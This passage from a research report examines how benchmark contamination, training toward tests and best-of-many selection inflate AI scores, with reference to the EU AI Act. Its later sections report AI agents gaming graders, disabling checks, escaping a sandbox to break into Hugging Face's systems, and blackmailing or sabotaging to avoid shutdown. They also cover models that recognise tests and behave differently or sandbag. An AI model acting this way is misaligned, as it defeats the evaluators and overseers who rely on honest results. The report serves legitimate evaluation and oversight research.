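The adjusted average may understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some leaked items unaided. In the worked example above, the adjustment would lower the score from 70.5% to 42%, although the model's real ability is 60%. If the probe caught every leak, ERNIE's average without leaks could be between 68.55 and 85.17, while Hy3's would be between 78.55 and 79.86. The study therefore shows that ERNIE's lead depends on items it had memorised, but not that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

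The matching rule also misses leaks. HumanEval+ contains the same problems as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and revised reference solutions, yet the rule counted only 6.1% of it as leaked for ERNIE. Qin and colleagues warn that a count of zero does not prove that the training data is clean. The rule can also overcount leaks. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but its sentences come in near-identical pairs, so a model that has one can write the other without having seen it.

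Older evidence suggests that such upsets are rare. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models from around 2024 on original and paraphrased items from four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect a leak large enough to affect rankings, because a model that researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8K's test items fell 17 places on the paraphrased items. Simulations suggested that some models would need an unfair advantage of about 16 points before the ranking changed much.

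The two findings are compatible. If every model has memorised a benchmark to about the same degree, all the scores rise and the ranking stays the same. ERNIE's case is unusual because one model had memorised far more than its rivals. Like the rebuilt image tests, Xiao and Cheng's result is more reassuring for a company choosing between models than for an authority enforcing an accuracy threshold.

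### Detecting leaks from outside

Someone who holds the training data can search it for test items. An outside auditor usually has only the model and must infer from its behaviour whether the test items were in its training data. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, June 2026) tried three leading methods for doing this on 25 models. In 335 trials where the answer was known, the methods were right 201 times, or 60%.

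LLM Dataset Inference looks for signs that a model was trained on a text, such as unusually high probabilities for each word. A single text gives too noisy a signal, so the method averages over many and compares the suspect set with texts that the model was certainly not trained on. The comparison is fair only if the two sets are otherwise alike. When the auditors used a benchmark's own test portion as the comparison set, the method wrongly indicated that OLMo 2, an earlier Olmo model, had been trained on MMLU and on DROP, a reading test, probably because the two portions differed in difficulty or style.

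Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a small model to write imitations, so it doesn't need unseen texts. With 2,000 texts per collection, about the size of a benchmark, the imitations were so poor that the method got 12 of 32 verdicts right. It got 23 right with nearly all of each collection, but benchmarks are not that large.

The remaining method, CoDeC, puts other items from the same benchmark in front of each item it checks. These examples usually help a model predict text that is new to it, but they help less or even interfere when it has memorised the text. CoDeC separated broad sources of training data from unrelated benchmarks, but it gave the training and test portions of one benchmark nearly the same score. This is a serious limitation for certification, because developers may legitimately train on a benchmark's training portion and the auditor needs to know whether they also used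 the test portion.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, a 2026 paper on the limits of such audits, separates two reasons for these failures. An audit is invalid if its comparison texts do not match the suspect texts, and underpowered if it is too small to detect the share of items that leaked. A rough calculation shows how easily an audit can be underpowered. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items leaked, and that a leak raises an item's familiarity score by one standard deviation. The average over all 1,000 then rises by only 0.05 standard deviations. In a comparison with 1,000 clean items, that is little more than one standard error, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the leak about three times in ten. In the other seven cases, the auditor would report no evidence of a leak, and a reader could easily conclude that nothing had leaked.

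Methods for detecting whether large collections were in a model's training data are improving. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the text a model returns, which is often all that a company's paid service provides. The method prompts the model for the next word with and without similar documents placed before the text, at the positions most likely to be informative. On 11 open base models, it flagged about 89% of the collections in the training data and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. At those rates, an auditor who thought there was a 50% chance that a collection was in the training data would lower that estimate to about 10% if the method did not flag it. But the unseen collections were all newer than the training data, so some of the difference in results may reflect their age or subject. The paper describes its audits of commercial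 models as mainly exploratory.

Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that after later training, most detection methods can perform close to guessing while the model's score stays inflated.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

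SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task comes from a problem that volunteers had already fixed in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the old code, and hidden tests check its repair. For a year and a half, most leading developers reported scores on it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores, and urged others to do the same.

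One reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Gemini, for example, recited one task's wording and the exact change to the code. Because GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions, another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed them. The test establishes that each model had seen some of the items, but not how many.

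The other reason was faulty tasks. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full set is flawed. Many of the hidden tests required details that were missing from the task description.

These faults make each other worse. The tests for one task required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't mention. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that version 4.1 had introduced a parameter with that name. A capable programmer new to the project would probably fail this task, while a model that had seen the release notes in training could pass, so a higher score on such items is evidence of exposure more than of skill.

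OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, having found fewer and milder leaks in it. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. A benchmark can therefore pass a contamination check and still be unfit for use because its tasks are flawed.

SWE-bench Verified's publisher advised abandoning it 18 months after publication, less than half the time the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI took to appear. If early drafts of a standard had named a particular benchmark, that benchmark could easily have been abandoned before the standard took effect.

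### What a provider can certify

A provider can truthfully certify that it searched its training data for test items. It can list the collections it searched, the date, the test items and the matching rule, and state how many matches it found and removed. Someone with access to the same data can repeat the search. But a search can't establish that no test item appears in the training data in any form, since the published filters missed more than 90% of the reworded equivalents in Olmo 3's data.

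Dates give a stronger guarantee of item separation. If evaluators write new items after a developer has collected its last training data, and keep them private, no training text can contain them, so no search is needed. The cutoff must cover post-training as well as pretraining, because the ZebraLogic puzzles entered through post-training. The guarantee no longer holds once the developer trains on newer data, unless the items have stayed private. It also covers only direct contamination, since evaluators can base a new question on an old case report that the training data may contain.

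Many providers of high-risk systems will have only part of the evidence that their model has not already seen the test items. For example, a company that sells essay-grading software built on another firm's general-purpose model can certify that its test essays are absent from the essays it used to adapt the model, but it must rely on its supplier's disclosures about the pretraining data. Angulo and colleagues argue that "unknown" should be an acceptable entry in such cases, because ruling out direct, derivative or temporal contamination often requires the training data or a verified cutoff date. An outside audit can't yet supply the missing evidence. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical detection may supplement records of where training data came from but cannot replace them.

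In the AI Act's defence, a provider can meet its definition of testing data by using new cases, because the definition does not require proof that the training data contained nothing similar. The grading company could use essays that pupils wrote after the model's cutoff date and that teachers marked without seeing the software's grades. It could certify that the model was not trained on these essays, and state separately that it does not know which older essays and marking guides were in the training data.

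## Training on tasks that resemble the test

A developer can keep every test item out of the training data and still train for the test. Suppose that programmers give coding agents 400 kinds of job, and that a benchmark's 100 tasks cover 40 of them. The developer studies the benchmark, writes thousands of new tasks of those 40 kinds and trains a model on them. The model then solves 90% of tasks of the 40 kinds and 60% of the rest. It scores 90% on the benchmark, but if users bring all 400 kinds equally often, it will solve only

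0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.63,

or 63% of their jobs.

No benchmark task appears in the training data, so the test has item separation. It lacks statistical independence because the developer used the benchmark to decide what to train on. Anyone could tell from the 100 test tasks which 40 kinds of task fill the training data, but not from a random sample of users' jobs. Replacing the test tasks with new, private ones of the same 40 kinds would not fix this, since the model would again solve about 90% of them. If users only brought jobs of those 40 kinds, 90% would be the right estimate of the model's success rate for them.

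A search for copies is unlikely to detect the problem. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a careful search that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared strings, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The developer's imitations would probably pass this search, because each is a different task of the same kind as a test item.

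In reinforcement learning, overlap between training and test items may be the lesser concern. Wang and colleagues briefly trained a small model with reinforcement learning on data that included half the questions from six benchmarks. The model averaged 39.7% on those benchmarks, compared with 40.5% after a similar run on other questions. However, training the model on worked answers to the same test questions at an earlier stage raised its average by 8.8 points more than training without them.

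### How reinforcement learning raises a benchmark score

Researchers now generate practice tasks in bulk. *Tmax* (2026) describes six projects that do so for terminal agents, which work through a computer's command line. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, explain in detail how such training works. They used 1,700 tasks to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In 1,000 of the tasks, the model had to change a real code repository, as in SWE-bench. In the other 700 it had to produce something in a command-line environment, as in a benchmark called Terminal-Bench. Each task went through the same steps:

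1. The model attempts the task eight times, in a harness, the software that supplies its tools and instructions and runs its commands.
2. Hidden tests score each attempt. The reward is the share of requested checks that the attempt passes, but it drops to zero if the attempt breaks any existing feature that the tests protect. Passing 3 of 12 checks earns 0.25, and passing all 12 while breaking one old feature earns nothing.
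3. The procedure compares each reward with the average of the eight.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.

Partial credit matters on hard tasks. If a model makes eight attempts at a task and each has a 10% chance of full success, all eight fail 43% of the time. With pass-or-fail marking, the model would learn nothing from those attempts.

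Training adjusts the model based only on the reward, so it strengthens whatever the higher-reward attempts have in common. Some of those habits are useful anywhere, such as rereading the request before finishing. Others help only with a similar grader, such as guessing which file names a test writer would check. Both kinds raise the score on a benchmark that shares the training tasks' format, tools and grader, so it is impossible to tell from the score alone which kind the model has learned.

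Mehta and colleagues have good evidence that their model learned useful habits. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried, by between 4.7 and 20.0 percentage points. Four of those benchmarks came out after they collected the training tasks, so nobody could have written the tasks to imitate them. The researchers also chose the final version in advance and tuned nothing on the benchmarks. Two of the gains came in harnesses the model had never trained in. The smallest gain was on SWE-bench Pro, whose format is among the closest to the training tasks, although its many broken tasks may have left little room for improvement.

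Their reading of individual runs supports the same conclusion. The original model's typical failed attempt at DeepSWE, one of the new benchmarks, passed 86% of the target tests. The model tended to leave out a requirement or to test only the cases its own code handled. On the tasks it newly solved, the trained model covered the whole request and based its tests on that request. These results call for some caution because the researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, and they ran each benchmark once. The 20-point gain is an increase from 1 to 5 solved tasks out of 20.

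*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) used a more direct check. Reinforcement learning raised success by 8.3 points on problems the model had trained on, 7.7 on new problems from the same code repositories, and 7.8 on problems from repositories left out of training. A model that had only memorised its training problems would have gained little on the new repositories.

Other training carries over much less. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, examined seven public models that developers had tuned for SWE-bench. Django, a web framework, supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the researchers wrote new tasks from Django's code. The models had to write a missing function, finish a half-written one or repair a broken one. Tuning for SWE-bench brought limited gains or none on these tasks.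 Models that the researchers trained on one of the three types of task did not get better at the other two.

The two studies are compatible. Mehta and colleagues tested their model as an agent that works in many steps, while Shibaev and colleagues gave each model a single attempt without agent software. Practice at investigating a repository may not help a model much when it has to complete a function in one attempt. In that case the model has learned a real skill, but one narrower than "coding ability", and a buyer who needs that skill gets the performance the score indicated.

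Even a narrow description of what a benchmark measures can overstate it. For *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built command-line tasks from recordings of people's terminal sessions. Across eight leading models and six agents, scores on these tasks had a correlation of only 0.20 with scores on Terminal-Bench. This is a rough estimate from a small number of systems, and it does not show that training caused the mismatch, though one would expect such a mismatch if developers train on artificial tasks. *Endless Terminals* (2026) reports that training on machine-made tasks raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and warns that these tasks resemble competitive programming more than the messy requests of real users.

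A developer can design tasks with this distinction in mind. In *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of agents that learn from experience, each group has five training tasks and five test tasks set in the same business. The designers specify which knowledge should carry over and what changes at test time. *GDPevo* warns that if the training tasks demonstrated the whole test procedure, agents could improve merely by reusing a template.

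### Altered tasks and hidden rules

Changing a familiar task slightly is one way to tell whether a model has the tested skill or has only fit the familiar version. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes before scoring anything, keeping the tested ability the same, and reporting the scores on both versions with their margins of error. A gap larger than chance would explain is then evidence, though not proof, that the model relies on a familiar pattern.

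In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the tests to match. One change requires lowercase file names. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers had already guarded against leaks by writing its 113 tasks from scratch and never submitting the solutions to the public projects concerned.

Qin, Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, using one harness for both sets of tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

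The altered tasks might just be harder. Someone could check this by giving both sets to human programmers and seeing whether their scores also drop by about 15 points. Even if the altered tasks are harder, the lower scores are the safer guide for a company whose work resembles DeepSWE but doesn't match it exactly. Kimi led on both sets, so the company would have chosen the same model based on the original scores, but it would have expected too much of either model.

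Kimi K3.1 Pro also appears to have information about rules that its instructions leave out. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades each task with hidden tests, some of which enforce details missing from the task description. Qin and colleagues had the model attempt 63 tasks once each, and an automatic judge looked for hidden rules that the model stated without having read them. The judge found such statements on 9 tasks (14.3%), against 1 (1.6%) for its predecessor, Kimi K3. If both models were equally prone to this, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. When the models were prompted to list their instructions, K3.1 Pro included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6.

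One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test enforces, although the task gives none. Music textbooks contain similar ranges, so the model could have relied on general knowledge. The earlier experiment that Qin and colleagues were repeating produced stronger evidence. In it, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and K3.1 kept following the old rule.

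The model probably learned the rules during post-training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models share a base and that the newer one had much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of task domains. The training text might have contained the test files, or the model might have practised on the benchmark's tasks or close copies and found by trial and error which unstated rules earned a reward. Item separation would have failed in either case. Qin and colleagues therefore treat the model's ability to state hidden rules as a sign of leaked test content, and its lower scores on altered tasks as a sign of fit to the original ones.

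A model trained to satisfy a grader can also act as if there is one when there isn't. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biology software company LatchBio, describes 2,544 runs of Kimi K3 on the company's own tests. The model kept referring to a "grader", even in tasks without one, and put much of its effort into working out what the test's author wanted. Its results were close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, although its coding scores matched those of much stronger models. This gap is weak evidence of fit to a grader, because biology and coding are so different. The model's preoccupation with a grader is stronger evidence, because step 4 of the training procedure would reinforce that habit.

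### Training on cases like a safety test

Anthropic had the same problem with a safety test. In 2025, it published a study that placed AI models in fictional dilemmas. In some of them, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attempt to train such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The model's pretraining data could not have contained the test, because pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the study.

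The researchers generated tens of thousands of new dilemmas with a similar structure and trained the model on responses that refused the unethical option. They also tried quite different data, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often each version misbehaved, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime).

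| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with refusals that discuss ethics | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More dilemmas of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas nearly eliminated the misbehaviour the test measured, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits of other situations. Training on the advice data produced nearly the same test score, about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better in an audit.

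Kutasov and colleagues saw the same pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on the similar dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. The researchers call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. They think it is sensible for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one trick, where the test covers nearly the whole problem.

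New tests can reveal misbehavior that an old test no longer detects. In a later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers explored new simulated settings after models had improved on the original blackmail tests. Some agents altered records and hid changes to code.

### The best of 30 versions

A score can be too high even if nobody trained for the test. Suppose a developer has 30 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and scores them all on the same 500 items. By chance, some will score above 60% and some below. The standard deviation of each score is

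√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.0219,

or 2.19 points. If the versions make their errors independently, the highest of 30 such scores lies on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. The winner should therefore score about 2.04 × 2.19 = 4.5 points too high, or 64.5%, though it is no better than the other 29. The usual 95% interval around that score runs from about 60.3% to 68.7% and just misses the truth.

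A legal threshold makes the effect worse. If a rule required 63%, each of these versions would have about a 9% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one of the 30 would pass is about 95%.

In practice, versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, so luck adds less to the winning version's score. If the versions' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the expected excess halves to 2.2 points. Versions also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Adding test items reduces the excess too, although it doesn't help when items have leaked. With 50,000 items and independent errors, the excess would be less than half a point. But the easiest remedy is to score the winner once on 500 new items, where its expected score is 60%.

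Reusing a test set does less harm when the developer chooses among versions fixed in advance. The margin of error then grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of versions, whereas if each version responds to earlier scores, the worst-case error can grow with the square root of the number of versions. A procedure that Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015 limits this error by restricting what the developer learns from the test set. The developer sees only a version's training score when it is close to the test score, and otherwise sees the test score with random noise added. This lets the developer make many queries while learning little about the particular test items.

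Anyone can download a public benchmark and score as many versions of a model on it as they like. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated querying of one test set as a way test information reaches a model, along with shared sources and near-duplicates in the data. Developers routinely query test sets this way. According to the RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on post-training, they use benchmark scores to choose the mix of training data, the training settings and the version they release.

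Even one version can produce several scores to choose from. Mehta and colleagues got 26.5% when they ran Kimi K2.7 Code on DeepSWE before training it further, while the public leaderboard lists 31.0% with the same harness. They used the higher figure as their baseline, which made their gain look smaller. A company promoting a product has an incentive to use the lower one.

Recent vendor announcements show that benchmark scores are hard to interpret unless vendors disclose how they obtained them. Backboard, a software company, reported that Kimi K3 solved 81 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, or 91%, with one attempt per task. It added that results vary between runs and sometimes drop materially. Official leaderboard submissions require at least five attempts per task. *Recursive Self Improvement for Coding Agents*, by the coding-agent maker Cline, describes 17 hours of automated improvements to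 how Cline's software works with Kimi K3, followed by a score of 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Whether that score predicts performance on new tasks depends on which tasks guided the improvements.

*The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) looked at one week's releases from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and complained that companies often publish scores with very little detail about the harness, prompts or sampling. Without that detail, readers can't tell how many configurations a developer tried before getting the published score. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would include leakage checks, the hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. To show whether the developer picked the best of many results, the audit trail would also need to state how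 many versions and runs the developer tried.

### Is a public benchmark validation data?

A lawyer could reply that the AI Act already covers this case, because a benchmark that helps a developer choose the data mix and training settings is validation data under Article 3, whatever the developer calls it. On this reading, the concept of testing data is sound, and the fault lies with developers who present a validation score as an independent evaluation.

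This answer works well for the 30 versions. The 64.5% is a validation score, and the Act's definition leads the provider to the remedy statisticians would recommend, a final test on items that played no part in the choice. The definition is clearer about tuning than about choosing among finished versions, but an authority could reasonably treat that choice as development too.

Under this reading, a provider of a high-risk system would need to log which scores its developers saw and what they decided afterwards. It would also need a fresh test set for the final evaluation. If the system failed and the developers used the result to improve it, that set would become validation data and the next candidate would need another. With 500 items per set, a system that passed on its fourth try would use up 2,000 items. A company that grades essays could collect enough of them, because pupils write new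 ones every term. Making new test sets would be much harder for a benchmark like SWE-Marathon, which has only 20 tasks, some estimated to take an expert 400 hours.

The grading company could keep using its supplier's work. If the supplier used public benchmarks to develop the underlying model, those benchmarks would be validation data for that model. The company's new essays could still serve as testing data for the grading system, as long as neither firm had used them to make choices.

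Claiming that current practice breaches the Act would usually be an overstatement. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, and a company that advertises a general-purpose model with a benchmark score is not necessarily offering that score as evidence under Article 10. Even for a high-risk system, the lawyer's reading is clearer about what a provider may call testing data than about whether the provider must have any.

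The reading is also hard to enforce. An authority can inspect a log, but it can't easily find out about scores that nobody recorded. It also can't tell from the model's parameters how many other versions the developer discarded.

A benchmark can also shape training when nobody looks at its scores. Mehta and colleagues' tasks have the same formats as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, although nobody chose the tasks to improve a benchmark score or tuned the training run on a benchmark. A provider might buy similar tasks from a supplier that had studied a benchmark. The provider could then truthfully say that it had never used the benchmark for tuning, even though its model had been trained thousands of times on tasks like those in the benchmark.

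The definition of testing data also does not rule out a new test whose cases resemble the training data. Suppose Anthropic had written new dilemmas of the kind it used in training, kept them private and used them once, just before release. They would have met the definition, and the model would probably have misbehaved on about 1% of them. The automated audits exposed the remaining problem because they used different situations. Article 10 requires data to reflect the setting of use, so an authority could demand tests on such situations, but it would first have to know which kinds of cases the developer had trained on.

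## Systems that look up answers or notice they are being tested

Fresh, private test items limit what a model sees before a test, but not what it does during the test. An agent with a command line or a browser may look up an answer instead of working it out. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Either problem can make a score misleading, even if the provider has followed every rule about data.

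### Answers found during a run

Angulo and colleagues call this kind of leak "acquired" contamination and sort the cases by where the answer was. Some answers are in the test environment. For example, a coding task built from an old bug may come with the project's version history, which may include the repair. Other answers are on the web. In the worst case, the agent reaches the answer only by breaking out of its isolated environment. An evaluator can remove the files and cut the network connection, but can't reliably prevent a breakout and can only hope to detect it.

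*Search-Time Data Contamination*, by Han, Mankikar and colleagues, describes what happens when an agent searches the web during a test and finds a page with the question and its answer. Writing the questions after the model's training cutoff doesn't prevent this once someone has posted the answers online.

How much leaks depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search the web in many steps before answering medical exam questions. On the MedQA benchmark, Tongyi DeepResearch retrieved the answer to 34 of 1,273 questions, or 2.7%. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions. A single certificate issued by MedQA's developers therefore could not have been accurate for both agents.

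On another medical benchmark, MedMCQA, Tongyi retrieved the answers to 24% of the questions. It got about 95% of these right, compared with 84.4% of the questions for which its searches found exam or data-hosting sites but no leaked question or answer. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, the leaks added about 0.24 × 10.5, or 2.5 points, to the overall score. Web access raised that score by about 15 points, from 72.5% to 87.3%, so most of the gain probably came from legitimate research. A hospital might keep that part of the gain, but it would lose the part from leaks because exam-preparation sites won't contain its patients' diagnoses.

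Evaluators can't cut off the web when they want to measure how well a system searches it, as with BrowseComp, a benchmark for browsing agents. In a revised system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described a better method for spotting answers reached by unintended routes. In the best single-agent run, Anthropic used it to find three such answers that the original method had missed, and marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a run with several cooperating agents, it flagged 11. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and repeated those 11 problems, the agents still solved eight, so an agent that finds a leaked answer might have solved the problem without it.

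The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates models, has searched its own past tests for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a tool that reads transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. It distinguishes two kinds of cheating: finding the solution rather than working it out, and "grader gaming", in which the agent exploits a flaw in the scoring.

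| Benchmark | What agents did | Type | Runs solved this way (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the web for answers and walkthroughs | Solution found | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | Solution found | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known software flaws) | Crashed the target server without exploiting the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

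The shares of runs in which agents found solutions by looking them up are far smaller than the 4.3-point margin of error on a 1,000-item test. But these shares are lower bounds, and they count all runs, including failures. If agents solved only 5% of a very hard test, looked-up solutions in 0.3% of all runs would make up 6% of the successes. Such solutions matter most when a regulator wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all, because a few successes may decide the answer.

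Hamin and Edelman suggest stating clear rules in the task prompt, among other measures, to make comparisons between models fair. Angulo and colleagues do not count such instructions as a control, because a certificate should not depend on whether the tested system obeys. Both can be right, since an instruction makes clear what counts as cheating, but an evaluator still has to check the transcript to see whether the agent complied.

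Only the people who ran the test can therefore vouch for it, and they need to record for each score whether the network was on, what they removed from the environment and whether anyone reviewed the transcripts. Few testers record this. Angulo and colleagues found that, of 21 published reports on systems that could have reached outside information, one clearly described such a precaution and seven more mentioned one without enough detail.

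In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key. OpenAI (2026) first announced that the agents had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most had already found the correct answer another way and that the later activity did not improve their scores. In August, the evaluator METR, working with Redwood Research, concluded that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it, and that their other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and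 collaboration*).

### How well models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Unlike contamination, it gives the model no information about the answers. For example, evaluators might test whether an agent that manages a company's files will delete any without permission. This test has no answer key to leak, but the result would still mislead them if the agent asked permission only when it suspected a test. Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or act recklessly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

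The most direct way to measure this ability is to ask the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether its purpose was to complete a practical task or to measure performance. The researchers chose the questions that worked best for each model. They report the AUC, which here is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had measured AUCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts, but they used different transcripts and questions, so the two studies don't show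 a trend.

These figures include some error. Every model tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, so a model can seem to recognise tests when it is partly reacting to writing style. The real transcripts also came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. Li and colleagues regard the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, provided that it answers honestly, an assumption nobody has tested.

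A second method is to count how often models mention being tested. Li and colleagues write that Apollo Research found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs on tests for scheming, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. In 2026, Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic wrote that evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized".

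Models may often recognise a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this recognition in the internal activity of six open models. They built a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other to an AI evaluator. At its best layer in each model, the probe separated real chats from honesty-test questions with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to such questions contained no sign that it had recognised a test.

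The probe may partly detect the difference in subject and style between chats and test questions. It also barely predicted which answers would mention a test. An auditor therefore can't substitute the probe for a count of such mentions, or the reverse, and a transcript with no mention of a test is weak evidence that the model treated the task as real.

### Whether behaviour changes

Recognising a test does no harm unless the model acts on it. The best evidence that models can do so comes from experiments on their internal activity. Li and colleagues cite several in which strengthening or removing the signal associated with being tested changed the model's safety-related behaviour. Heidari and colleagues found that strengthening the signal also made models talk more about being tested, though this is weaker evidence than a change in what models do.

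Some evidence also comes from models that nobody had altered in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes reasoning about how a grader or monitor works from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result. The card's flagged examples of both show that oversight gaming happens, but they cannot show how much it changes an average score. Li and colleagues say it is an open problem whether models act on recognizing a test when nobody has asked them about it.

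Evaluators already have to decide what to do without that knowledge. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model's outputs so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

### The assumption that fails

A held-out test supports a claim about use only if the model's behaviour under test is a sample of its behaviour in use. Suppose the file-managing agent recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real tasks for tests. That corresponds to an AUC of about 0.88 if its suspicion follows a bell curve in each group, which is close to the best result in *EvalDetectBench*. Suppose also that it deletes files without permission in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real, and never in the others. The rates of unauthorised deletion are then

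in the test: 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2%;

in use: 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08, or 8%.

With 18,400 test tasks, Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of one percentage point, so the evaluators would report a rate between 1% and 3%. This agent is an extreme case because it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but any difference in behaviour between the two settings causes the same kind of error.

Better data would not remove the error. The evaluators could achieve all four kinds of independence by drawing their tasks at random from real work done after the model's training cutoff, keeping them private, using them once and having an independent laboratory run the test. The agent could still search the web for answers and recognise the test from something outside the data, such as an email account with no history or a simulated colleague who replies instantly.

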